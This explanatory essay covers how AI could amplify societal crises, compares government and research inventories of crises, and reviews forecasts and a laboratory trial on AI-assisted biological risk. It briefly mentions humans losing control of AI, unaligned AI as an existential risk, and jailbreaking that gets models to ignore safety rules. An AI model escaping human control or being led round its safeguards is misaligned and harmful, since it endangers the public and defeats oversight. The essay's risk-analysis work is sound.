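# Societal crises that AI could worsen, and how foresight exercises use them in scenarios

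## What a societal crisis is and how AI can make one worse

A societal crisis is an event or process that overwhelms the institutions a society relies on and threatens many people at once. Pandemics and wars are familiar examples. An election whose result half the country rejects can also become a crisis, as can a breakdown of the courts, a failure to deliver money and supplies where people need them, or the gradual loss of knowledge a society needs to run itself. There is no agreed standard list of crises. Governments, international bodies and researchers draw up their own lists to help them prepare, and for many entries they now ask whether artificial intelligence could make the crisis more likely, more severe or harder to manage.

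That question differs from the better-known one of whether an AI system could cause a catastrophe by itself. Most of the crises on these lists are far older than computers, and AI is one cause among several. Amplification here means that AI makes a crisis more likely, more severe or faster, or weakens the response to it.

An event is a societal crisis only if it overwhelms the institutions that are meant to deal with it. A house fire is a calamity for one family, but it isn't a societal crisis if the fire brigade can put it out. Disaster officials use a related term, "disaster", which has a lower threshold. *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology*, from Dominica's Office of Disaster Management, defines a disaster as a serious disruption of how a community or society functions, at any scale, and traces it to hazardous events interacting with "conditions of exposure, vulnerability and capacity".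 AI can act on exposure, vulnerability and capacity separately.

### The parts of a risk

When a river floods a town after a week of rain, the flood is the hazard, the harmful event itself. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, the United Nations' reference guide to the field, defines a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption, which includes cyber attacks as well as storms.

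Exposure means the people and systems in the hazard's path. In the town, that is everyone and everything on the low streets. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), about 6.3 million properties in England are in areas at risk of flooding.

Vulnerability is how easily the people and systems in a hazard's path come to harm. In the same flood, an eighty-year-old tenant who has no car and whose landlord won't let him raise the power sockets can suffer far more than a neighbour who owns her house, drives and has fitted a flood barrier. The UK Government names age, mobility, money and renting as the factors that decide whether someone can get out in time or protect a home.

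A fourth term, capacity, covers whatever the town can bring to bear: pumps, boats, trained crews, savings.

The *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015*, from the UN's disaster-reduction office, UNISDR, treats risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and normally expresses it as the probability of a loss over a given period. A flood over an empty marsh is not a disaster, because nobody is there to be harmed. A town's risk can also rise while its rainfall stays the same. If the town builds on its flood plain or lets its pumps rust, the next ordinary flood does more harm. Much of the case that AI could amplify crises is similar, in that AI could increase exposure or vulnerability without changing the hazard itself.

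Risks also differ in how quickly they develop. The flood is an acute risk, a distinct event that calls for an emergency response. The warming climate that makes such floods more common is a chronic risk, which builds up over years. The Environment Agency estimates that the number of properties at risk of flooding in England could rise from 6.3 million to 8 million by 2050. Chronic risks do harm of their own and also make acute risks more likely and more serious, which is why the UK Government set out to study the two together in its *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025. *Global polycrisis*, a paper on how crises become entangled, similarly argues that a crisis arises when a fast-moving trigger meets slow-moving stresses. In the flood example, the wet week is the trigger, and the stresses are decades of building and warming.

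The UK Government classes AI as a chronic risk. This fits how the technology spreads, but it can mislead people about how suddenly harm can occur. An AI-assisted cyber attack on a town's water supply, for example, would be an acute event that happened in one night.

### Risk factors and direct sources

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls this kind of indirect danger an existential risk factor. An existential risk is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, either through extinction or through a collapse from which humanity never recovers. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes Ord's risk factors as situations or events that may not themselves be existential risks but that either raise the probability of an existential catastrophe or reduce our ability to respond to one.

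Great-power war is the standard example. Humanity recovered from two world wars that killed tens of millions of people, so it could recover from another. But such a war could push the countries involved towards using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and they would spend heavily on inventing worse ones. It would also make cooperation much harder against an unrelated threat, such as a new disease.

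Ord took the idea of a risk factor from public health. Researchers there sort ill health by its direct cause, such as cancer or heart disease, but they also ask how much of the total would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord asks the same question about war. He suggests that if the great powers were certain not to fight this century, perhaps a tenth of all existential risk would disappear. He puts the total risk at about one in six, so a tenth of it is between one and two percentage points. These figures are one philosopher's judgements, and nobody has measured them. By these estimates, a risk factor can matter as much as many of the dangers that are listed separately.

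A direct source of catastrophe, by contrast, causes the destruction itself, as a large asteroid would. The same event can cause a catastrophe directly and also make other dangers worse. *Great power conflict*, by 80,000 Hours, treats war as a direct source, with a best guess of between 0.05% and 2% for the chance of an existential catastrophe *directly* due to war in the next century. Ord's tenth covers all the risk that would disappear along with the wars, including their effect on other dangers, so adding the two figures would count some nuclear wars twice.

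AI can also be both a direct source of existential risk and a risk factor. Ord estimates a one-in-ten chance that unaligned AI, meaning advanced systems whose aims conflict with ours, will cause an existential catastrophe within the coming century. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI need not be as capable as a human to be a risk factor. In one causal chain they diagram, governments that merely believe they are in an AI arms race may cooperate less, skimp on safety and spend on autonomous weapons. All of this makes armed conflict more likely, and armed conflict is itself a risk factor. They present this as a hypothesis, showing that such paths are plausible without estimating how much risk they add.

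The idea of a risk factor also applies to outcomes less severe than extinction. For example, widespread distrust of doctors is a risk factor for an epidemic.

### Four routes of amplification

Ord's definition has two parts, probability and response. Finer distinctions are useful for crises short of extinction because the remedies differ.

AI can raise the **likelihood** of a crisis. The UK Government gives the example of cyber attacks, which AI can make easier for people without the skill to launch by automating the work. With more people making more attempts, more attacks will succeed, even if no individual attacker gets better.

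**Severity** is how much damage follows once the crisis has begun. Someone could use AI to make a crisis more severe on purpose, for example by designing a more dangerous pathogen. The same could happen unintentionally if all the hospitals in a region came to depend on one AI service to run their wards. This would increase exposure, in the sense used above, because a single fault would reach every hospital at once.

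**Speed** matters separately from severity because institutions need time to act. The council has time to meet, call in engineers and switch to manual control if an attack on the town's flood gates takes a week, but not if software completes it in an hour.

The last way AI can worsen a crisis is by weakening the **response**, even if the hazard itself is unchanged. The UK Government expects that AI-enabled disinformation could increase mistrust in government and the media. During a flood, that mistrust could lead people to ignore a real evacuation order or follow a fake one towards the water.

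The ways AI can worsen a crisis can combine with each other and with problems unrelated to AI. In a short scenario in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, AI-designed ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment) makes attacks more frequent and more harmful. Firms try to hire more defenders, but there aren't enough in the labour market, so many firms remain vulnerable. AI doesn't cause this shortage, but the same ransomware would do much less harm without it.

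A calculation with invented numbers shows why combinations deserve attention. An attacker who disables the town's flood gates would flood 1,000 homes, and repair crews can make 100 homes a day habitable again. The last household waits ten days and the average household waits five, so the town loses 5,000 household-days. If the chance of such an attack is 1% a year, the expected loss is the chance multiplied by the damage, or 50 household-days a year. Now suppose AI doubles the chance and something else halves the crews.

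| Case | Chance per year | Household-days lost if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 5,000 | 50 |
| Likelihood doubled | 2% | 5,000 | 100 |
| Response halved | 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| Both | 2% | 10,000 | 200 |

Each change alone adds 50 to the loss, but together they raise it to 200 because the two doublings multiply. An analyst who studied them separately and added the results would expect a loss of 150.

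Damage does not always grow in step with the shortage of crews. Suppose 90 people need a boat before nightfall and the crews can fetch 100. Everyone gets out. With half the crews, only 50 people can be fetched, and 40 are left on their roofs. If the full crews could fetch 200, the town could lose half of them and still rescue everyone. Spare capacity lets a response absorb large losses, but a response near its limit fails abruptly, which is when a bad flood becomes a crisis.

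### AI can also reduce the risk

AI can also push each of these quantities the other way. The UK Government says AI can help predict hazards, aid disaster recovery and discover new drugs. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen grant that AI could become a powerful tool against existential risks, but they treat its benefits as outside their scope. Their paper therefore can't show whether AI makes the world more dangerous on balance, and they don't claim that it can.

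AI's net effect probably has to be judged one crisis at a time. It usually depends on what was limiting the attacker or the rescuer before AI. A better flood forecast that gives an extra day's warning helps a town with buses much more than a town without them. In the ransomware example, skilled defenders were scarce. If AI can do part of their work, it eases the shortage that made the attacks so damaging, provided that firms with no security staff also manage to install it. People are likely to disagree about whether those firms will.

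### What AI systems can do in late 2026

How much AI can worsen a crisis depends on what it can do. *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) cites METR, an organisation that measures the length of software tasks AI systems can complete unaided about half the time. That length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours by February 2026. The office cautions that succeeding half the time on software tasks does not imply the same independence in other work. The UK Government says AI is making cyber attacks faster and more efficient to launch. The evidence on biology is less direct. Leading systems outperform PhD-level experts on some open-ended science questions, and the Government Office for Science cites the developer Anthropic's finding that systems crossed a threshold in 2025 beyond which they substantially raise the risk of severe misuse. The UK Government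 says only that frontier AI *may* help someone design a biological weapon. It also says that people can use AI to create increasingly convincing misinformation, but this does not establish how many people change their minds as a result. These assessments date from mid-2026 or earlier, and the Government Office for Science expects capabilities to keep rising, so they probably understate what later systems will be able to do.

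### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast assigns a probability to an outcome, such as a one-in-fifty chance that a river floods this winter. With enough forecasts, anyone can check the forecaster's record by seeing whether events given a one-in-fifty chance happen about one time in fifty.

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, which planners use to test a plan. In a flood scenario, for example, a river overflows and the police close the bridge that residents need to cross to reach the emergency shelter. The scenario exposes a flaw in the plan, even though nobody claims that these events will happen. Written scenarios are among the main tools of foresight exercises, which are organised attempts to explore possible futures and also include surveys, workshops and role-play. The Government Office for Science says that its five scenarios for AI in 2030 are not predictions, and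 it gives no likelihood for any of them.

Emergency planners also use the word "scenario" more narrowly. For each risk, the UK Government prepares for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, this is a two-week flood in a large urban area that leaves people without electricity or telecommunications for several weeks. Planners assign this scenario a likelihood because there are long records of past floods.

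With a record like that, an analyst can attempt what PreventionWeb calls probabilistic modelling, which covers all possible scenarios with their likelihoods and impacts. Where AI plays a part, the record is short and the technology changes from year to year, so estimates vary widely. The 80,000 Hours guess about war runs from 0.05% to 2%, a fortyfold range from a single author. The Government Office for Science calls this deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and collecting more data does not settle the matter. The UK Government says it assesses chronic risks, including AI, by a separate method because their systemic and enduring nature makes the usual probabilistic assessments less effective.

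Scenarios let planners prepare for a crisis even when they disagree about how likely it is. Two officials whose estimates of the chance of a flood differ by a factor of forty can still agree that the shelter is on the wrong side of the river. They can't use the scenario to decide how much to spend on moving the shelter, because that depends on how likely the flood is. Planners also have to be careful about adding detail, which makes a scenario easier to believe but less likely to come true, since every detail has to be right.

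## How lists of crises are drawn up and where they place AI

A crisis inventory is a list of possible crises, sorted into categories, that is meant to keep planners from overlooking any. Its compilers must decide what counts as a separate crisis and which crises deserve attention first. AI makes both decisions harder because it could be listed as a crisis of its own, as a cause of others, or as both. Existing lists differ in where they place it. AI comes fifth in one ranking and thirtieth in another from the same survey, and it does not appear in a United Nations catalogue of 302 hazards.

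### Listing everything

Tähtinen, Toivonen and Rashidfarokhi (2024), researchers at Aalto University in Finland, tried to list every crisis a society might face. For *Landscape and domains of possible future threats*, they searched 1,714 documents, consulted 54 experts and identified 153 possible crises. They thought that earlier lists focused too much on threats known from history and on the concerns of individual organisations.

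The inventory sorts its 153 crises using PESTLE, a checklist that stands for political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental. According to *What could go wrong*, a newsletter review of catastrophe lists, 34 of the crises are political, 32 environmental, 31 technological, 25 social and health, 23 economic and 8 legal. "Uncontrolled AI" is one of the technological crises, in a group of ten that also includes the militarisation of space. AI could also contribute to pandemics, which are listed under social and health, and to disinformation, which is listed under political. A reader who looked up AI might find just the one entry out of 153 and conclude that AI hardly matters.

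The number of crises listed in a category doesn't measure how dangerous that category is. Fifteen of the 34 political crises are conflicts between states, which another compiler might have listed as a single entry, "war". Similarly, the count of eight legal crises doesn't show that courts are safer than banks.

The same team had already published a shorter list in full in *Evading Danger* (Tähtinen, Toivonen and Rashidfarokhi, 2023), which studied how crises affect buildings and property markets. They began with 249 sources, including news articles, journal papers and global risk reports. They also searched science fiction films and books for crises that have never happened. This gave them 115 crises, and a questionnaire to 54 experts in spring 2021 added 13 more, for a total of 128.

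The printed list includes "extra-terrestrial encounter/attack" and "sudden population decline" twice each, so it has at most 126 different crises. "Humans lose control of the artificial intelligence" is number 85, between robots replacing the workforce and a lack of critical building materials. The list is weak evidence of how experts see AI today, because the experts answered more than a year before the release of ChatGPT and only 17% of the 324 people approached took part.

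Tähtinen and colleagues deliberately didn't rank their 128 crises by probability. They argue that nobody can know the future, and that a compiler who keeps only the likely crises may leave out one that is possible and very harmful. This is a good reason to make the list long, but an unranked list doesn't show an official with one budget where to start.

### Hazards that could become global catastrophes

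Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) wrote *Hazards with Escalation Potential* for the UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations. They started with the 302 hazards that the two institutions had already catalogued and narrowed the list by asking which could escalate into a global catastrophe, meaning a disaster beyond the combined control of governments and the private sector.

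As a rough threshold, they used the death of at least 10% of the world's population, or a lasting change in humanity's course from which recovery is still possible. They admit that the 10% is arbitrary. COVID-19 killed about 0.1%, so a pandemic would have to be around a hundred times deadlier to reach that figure.

The researchers surveyed specialists linked to the UN office and used 254 responses. For each hazard they counted how many respondents thought it could escalate and how many thought it could not, and they calculated agreement as the share who said yes. All 26 people who judged international armed conflict said yes, which gives 100%. Flash floods received 38 yes answers and 39 no answers, which gives 49%. The researchers dropped any hazard with fewer than five responses and kept the ten with the highest agreement:

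- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption and hazards from internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict and the environmental damage it causes

This scoring method favours hazards that only a few like-minded specialists chose to judge. A hazard with five yes answers and no dissent would score higher than one with 99 yes answers and a single no. This may be why algal blooms made the list alongside nuclear winter. Flash floods got more yes answers than armed conflict but were left off because other people disagreed. Stauffer and colleagues say that the ten hazards are neither ranked nor exhaustive.

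AI could not have been among the ten because it wasn't in the catalogue of 302 hazards. Respondents pointed out that AI and climate change were missing, and the researchers added both, outside the ten, as processes that can create, modify or amplify other hazards. They suggest that the catalogue omitted the two because each covers many hazards, or because they are still emerging. An AI-related hazard, for example, could be biological, such as an engineered pathogen, or social, such as an economic crash.

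This inventory comes closest to treating AI as an amplifier. Stauffer and colleagues say that AI could magnify hazards, exposures and vulnerabilities, the three parts of risk in the flood example. If AI helps someone make a deadlier pathogen, the hazard grows. If a health agency relies on an AI system that fails to detect an outbreak, the response starts late. They also call AI an existential risk in its own right. They drew these mechanisms from published research and didn't estimate how much AI adds to any of the ten.

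The catalogue also limited what the survey could find about politics. It contains 88 biological hazards and only 8 societal ones, most of which concern conflict and the economy. Respondents could point out omissions, as they did with AI, but those worried about elections or courts had few hazards to vote on.

### Ranking risks by survey

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) sorts 33 risks into economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological categories. It ranks them according to the concerns of more than 1,300 survey respondents, including people in government, business and universities, with separate rankings for 2026, the next two years and the next ten.

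| Risk | 2026 | Two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation (sanctions, tariffs and the like) | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| State-based armed conflict | 2 | 5 | outside the top 10 |
| Extreme weather | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8 | 30 | 5 |
| Cyber insecurity | 9 | 6 | 8 |

AI ranks eighth for 2026, thirtieth over two years and fifth over ten, partly because the rankings come from different questions. For 2026, respondents picked the one risk that worried them most, and 4%, or roughly fifty people, picked AI. The rankings for the longer periods use scores for how severe each risk would be. A risk can rank high on first choices because a small group is very worried about it, even if most other people give it a low severity score.

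The jump from thirtieth to fifth is more informative, because both ranks come from severity scores. It is the largest rise of any of the 33 risks. To explain the low two-year rank, the World Economic Forum suggests that respondents may think harm from AI is still distant, or may see it as part of other risks, such as armed conflict or disinformation. The rankings don't show which explanation is right. Respondents who think the harm is distant expect little trouble from AI soon, but those who count it as part of disinformation, which ranks second, may expect a great deal.

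The report's own chapter on AI supports the second reading, at least as a description of the problem. In it, the World Economic Forum warns of elections in which voters can't agree whether the evidence is real, of human skills wasting away as AI takes over tasks, and of military systems that misidentify threats. It argues that AI stands apart from earlier technologies because failures could spread from one domain to another, for example from lost jobs to extremism. (The survey also asks which risks are linked, and the resulting map is a better guide to such chains than the ranking.)

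Technology has become much more prominent in these surveys. In 2022 only two technological risks made the top lists, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global risks in 2026 and over the past 5 years* (2026): cyber insecurity was seventh on the two-year list, and a general category for harmful technological advances was eighth on the ten-year list. This shows that respondents have become more worried, but not that the danger has grown by the same amount, since they read the same news.

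*Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), from the Canadian government's foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, lists 35 possible disruptions collected from published work, interviews and workshops. About 500 officials, foresight experts and others scored each one from 1 to 5, separately for likelihood and impact, and said when it might occur. They also said which other disruptions it would make more likely.

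"Artificial intelligence runs wild" ranked sixth on the combined score, and respondents expected it in about six years, around 2030. The entry describes AI spreading faster than society can adapt, while most people don't understand where others are using it. It doesn't refer to a machine escaping human control. Respondents ranked it tenth for likelihood and outside the top ten for impact. "People cannot tell what is true and what is not" ranked first on the combined score. Respondents expected it within about three years, and AI-generated content is a large part of that entry too.

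The Canadian unit sorted its disruptions into society, economy, environment, politics and geopolitics, and health, with no category for technology. A column by Carol Hughes, an NDP member of Canada's parliament, lists the AI entry under society, next to downward social mobility. The Finnish team put AI under technology instead, and either choice is defensible.

World war had the highest impact score of all 35 disruptions but didn't make the combined top ten, because respondents thought it less likely. Policy Horizons Canada responded by adding eight "underanticipated" disruptions that its analysts believed deserved more thought, including world war and antibiotics that no longer work. It reasoned that people sometimes call an event improbable because they find it hard to imagine. This correction is sensible, but it makes the final selection depend partly on the judgement of a few analysts.

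The two surveys' rankings differ, but respondents to both expected trouble with false information soon and broader trouble from AI several years later. Policy Horizons Canada has since devoted a whole study to AI, *Foresight on AI* (2026), with four scenarios that the unit says are not predictions.

### A list set by law

The US Congress decided that the government needed an assessment of the very worst risks. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) quotes the definitions in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The Act defines an existential risk as the potential for human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as one large enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" across the world. Ord's definition of existential risk is broader because it also covers a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

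The research organisation RAND (2024) assessed six threats for the Department of Homeland Security: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It concluded that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably rise further over the next decade, though the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes should stay about the same.

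RAND's list of six risks gives AI its own entry, on a par with nuclear war. The harms RAND says AI could contribute to include nuclear war and pandemics, which also have their own entries, as well as environmental damage, disruption of government, the economy and critical infrastructure, and a loss of human control over the future. Anyone adding up the six risks would have to decide whether an AI-assisted pandemic belonged under AI or under pandemics, to avoid counting it twice.

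Lists of this kind tend to resemble one another. *What could go wrong* describes Sepasspour's review of 31 books and 7 reports on global catastrophic risk, which identified the eight most common dangers. These are RAND's six plus biotechnology and ecological collapse. The agreement counts for less because people who write about catastrophe read each other's work. Governments have paid these dangers very uneven attention. The same newsletter reports that Boyd and Wilson searched United Nations documents for a study published in 2020 and found that nuclear war made up 69% of explicit mentions of existential risk, while AI received little or no attention.

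### Separating acute from chronic risks

The UK Government lists acute risks, which develop quickly, in its National Risk Register, and chronic risks, which develop more slowly and include AI, in a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Emergency planners use the register to decide what to have ready, so it leaves out risks below a minimum likelihood and covers only the near future.

These limits make sense for a council deciding how many boats to buy. They work less well for very rare, very large events, since a tiny chance of an enormous loss can matter as much as a moderate chance of a small one. The newsletter *What could go wrong* compared five countries' assessments and found that the UK covered most of the major global risks but not asteroids and comets, while Switzerland covered those as well. A minimum likelihood for inclusion would explain the difference, though the newsletter found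 no clear pattern in what countries include.

Because AI is in the separate analysis, readers can't see how it compares with a flood or a power cut. When AI contributes to a sudden event, such as the attack on a town's water supply, emergency planners need the plan for a cyber attack, which is one of the acute risks.

### Sorting by what breaks and sorting by cause

Most of the categories so far describe the part of society in which the damage appears: health, the economy, politics. Researchers who study AI often sort by cause instead. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews several such schemes. One of them asks who is accountable and has six types of risk:

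- diffusion of responsibility
- effects bigger than expected
- effects worse than expected
- wilful indifference
- criminal weaponisation
- state weaponisation

Another scheme sorts dangers by whether they arise before or after a system goes into use, and by whether their cause is inside or outside the system.

An outbreak of a pathogen designed with the help of AI is a pandemic in an inventory sorted by domain. In one sorted by accountability, its category depends on who caused it and how. It is criminal weaponisation if a terrorist did it and state weaponisation if an army did. If a company's research tool produced the design by accident, the outbreak belongs under effects worse than expected, or under wilful indifference if the managers had known about the problem and carried on. Criminal weaponisation would also include crimes unrelated to disease, such as an attack on a power grid or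 a forged recording of a candidate.

A list that sorts crises by domain suits a hospital director preparing for an outbreak, who needs beds, masks and nurses whoever released the pathogen. A regulator trying to prevent the outbreak needs a list sorted by cause, because a careless AI company and an army call for different measures, company rules for the first and a treaty for the second. Arguing over which kind of list is correct is mostly a waste of time, since the two serve different purposes.

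The taxonomy of systemic AI risks that Risto Uuk and colleagues published in 2024 combines the two. They reviewed 86 papers and identified 13 categories of risk, ranging from environmental harm and discrimination to governance failures and loss of control, and listed the sources of these risks separately. The taxonomy is useful to readers who start with AI and want to know what harm it could do. But a review of papers about AI risk can't show how large AI's share of a crisis is, because it leaves out the pandemics and wars in which AI plays no part. Estimating that share requires starting with the crisis and asking what AI changes.

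A third approach pairs AI with the thing it endangers. In a 2024 study by Dal Prá and colleagues, also described in *What could go wrong*, 32 scientists proposed 96 neglected global risks and narrowed them to 15. At least four of the 15 involve AI: its use in nuclear weapons systems, its use in making biological weapons, autonomous weapons, and the collapse of shared truth. An official can learn far more about what to do from an entry such as "AI in nuclear weapons systems" than from "uncontrolled AI". But such a list grows quickly, since 153 crises could produce 153 pairings with AI alone.

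### Six crises compared with the inventories

The table shows the nearest entry in five inventories for each of six crises: pandemics, war, failed elections, breakdown of law, misallocated money and supplies, and loss of knowledge. The six are a selection from longer lists, and none of the inventories uses these six as its categories. The matches are approximate, and a dash means that the inventory's shortlist has no close equivalent.

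| Crisis | Tähtinen and colleagues, 2023 list | Stauffer and colleagues, ten hazards | World Economic Forum | Policy Horizons Canada | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | Pandemic | Deadly pandemics | Infectious diseases | Healthcare systems collapse | Severe pandemics |
| War | Attack by a foreign country | International armed conflict | State-based armed conflict | World war breaks out | Nuclear war |
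| Failed elections | Crisis of democracy | – | Misinformation and disinformation | Democratic systems break down | – |
| Breakdown of law | Mistrust towards the legal system | – | Erosion of human rights and civic freedoms | Democratic systems break down | – |
| Misallocated money and supplies | Fiscal crisis; extensive corruption | – | Insufficient public infrastructure and societal protections | Emergency response is overwhelmed | – |
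| Loss of knowledge | Older generations' knowledge not passed on; suppression of science | – | Adverse outcomes of AI (loss of skills) | People cannot tell what is true and what is not | – |

Pandemics and war have a match in every column. The other four crises have none in the two inventories that cover only global catastrophes, and the high threshold for inclusion is probably the main reason. It's hard to see how a disputed election could kill a tenth of humanity by itself. But it could leave a country without a working government when a pandemic arrives, which makes it a risk factor in Ord's sense. Inventories that list only direct sources of catastrophe will tend to leave it out.

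Loss of knowledge has the weakest matches. Only the Finnish list has entries that fit it well, and there are two of them. The World Economic Forum discusses the loss of skills as one possible effect of AI, and the Canadian entry is mainly about false information, although it mentions that research could become harder. Survey respondents may have overlooked the loss of knowledge because it is gradual, or they may have considered it and thought it less serious than the other crises.

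The six leave out many crises, including environmental disaster, infrastructure failure, financial crashes and mass unemployment. Environmental disaster is the largest omission, accounting for 32 of the 153 crises in the Finnish inventory and half of the World Economic Forum's top ten over the next decade. Policy Horizons Canada warns that AI's demand for energy and water could strain supplies and speed up climate change. Infrastructure failure is left out even though the Canadian respondents ranked cyber attacks on critical infrastructure fourth, two places above AI itself. These omissions are not evidence that AI matters less to the crises left out, and AI-assisted cyber attacks give good reason to think that it matters a lot to infrastructure failure.

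The six also overlap. A disputed election often ends up in court, so a breakdown of law can turn a close result into a crisis. Suppose a health ministry sends most of its vaccine to the wrong region during an epidemic, and the staff who would once have noticed the error have retired. The resulting deaths belong under pandemics, misallocated supplies and loss of knowledge, so adding up the harm under each heading would count them three times.

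## Pandemics

Pandemics appear on almost every list of crises, and AI could make them more likely or more severe. It could help someone start one deliberately. It could also speed up laboratory research, and more experiments mean more chances for a pathogen to escape. Once a disease is spreading, people could use AI to produce false information that weakens the response. Most measurements of these risks so far concern deliberate attacks.

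### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Someone who wants to cause an epidemic needs knowledge, practical skill and materials. AI can supply the knowledge, and perhaps some of the skill, to people who have neither, so more people could attempt an attack, as with AI-assisted cyber attacks.

There is no record of AI-assisted epidemics to count, so *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) relies on risk estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that 59% of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory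 work. Some of the experts came from think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity, where people probably worry about AI more than most biologists do, but the superforecasters gave similar answers.

The main question was how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028, and the median expert put the chance at 0.3%. That threshold is about a seventieth of COVID-19's reported death toll and far below the tenth of humanity that a global catastrophe had to kill in the United Nations study.

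The researchers then asked how the answer would change if AI gained various capabilities. The median answer rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong.

They asked about safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The median estimate was 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them. In the version with safeguards, AI companies kept their leading models private and protected them against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules), and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. The 0.4% does not show how far safeguards would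 lower the 1.5%, because the experts gave that figure in answer to a different question.

A 0.3% chance of such an epidemic each year means about a 3% chance of at least one in ten years, because the chance of having none in that time is 0.997^10, or about 0.97.

| Assumption | Chance in 2028 | Chance over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the test | 1.5% | 14% |
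| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

The last column assumes that the yearly chance stays constant. The experts did not claim that it would, and AI is unlikely to stay the same for ten years.

The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that by April 2025 it could match the top team of virologists. Most participants in the institute's study had not expected this until after 2030, but it happened before the study was published. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) likewise found that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists.

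The figure of 1.5% a year looks more like a judgement of what matching the top team would mean, made before any model had done so, than an estimate of the present risk. Some months after o3 matched the top team, the institute put a similar question to 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, and the median answer was again 0.3%. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. The comparison between the two surveys is limited because the panels differed and some of the later respondents may not have known how well o3 had done.

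### A trial with novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices carry out experiments, rather than just answer questions about them. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The other half could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

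The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference easily explained by chance.

Participants with AI did make more partial progress. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without AI. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they devised afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people using AI came to think less of it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

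This null result doesn't show that AI gives no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but there were so few successes in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the AI group would have had nine or ten successes instead of about five, and a trial of this size would have detected that difference only about 36% of the time.

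The trial is evidence against a very large effect, at least for beginners using the models of mid-2025. It also shows that success on computer-based tasks doesn't always carry over to the laboratory. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on such tasks as novices without it, and beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that beginners don't know what to ask or can't tell when an answer is wrong. That would help explain the laboratory result, since the models there often recommended the wrong materials.

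The researchers supplied the laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, which made the trial easier than a real attempt. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, might already be a trained biologist and could use newer models. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with the models of 2026.

The forecasters had expected AI to help much more. Before they saw the results, their median guess was that 12% of beginners would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' guesses were the furthest from the results, at 30% and 40%. After the forecasters saw the results, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked them to estimate the risk if a later trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and the median was 0.7%. Forecasters had therefore underestimated how soon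 AI would pass a virology test and then overestimated how much it would help a beginner. These errors in both directions are a reason to treat all these percentages with caution.

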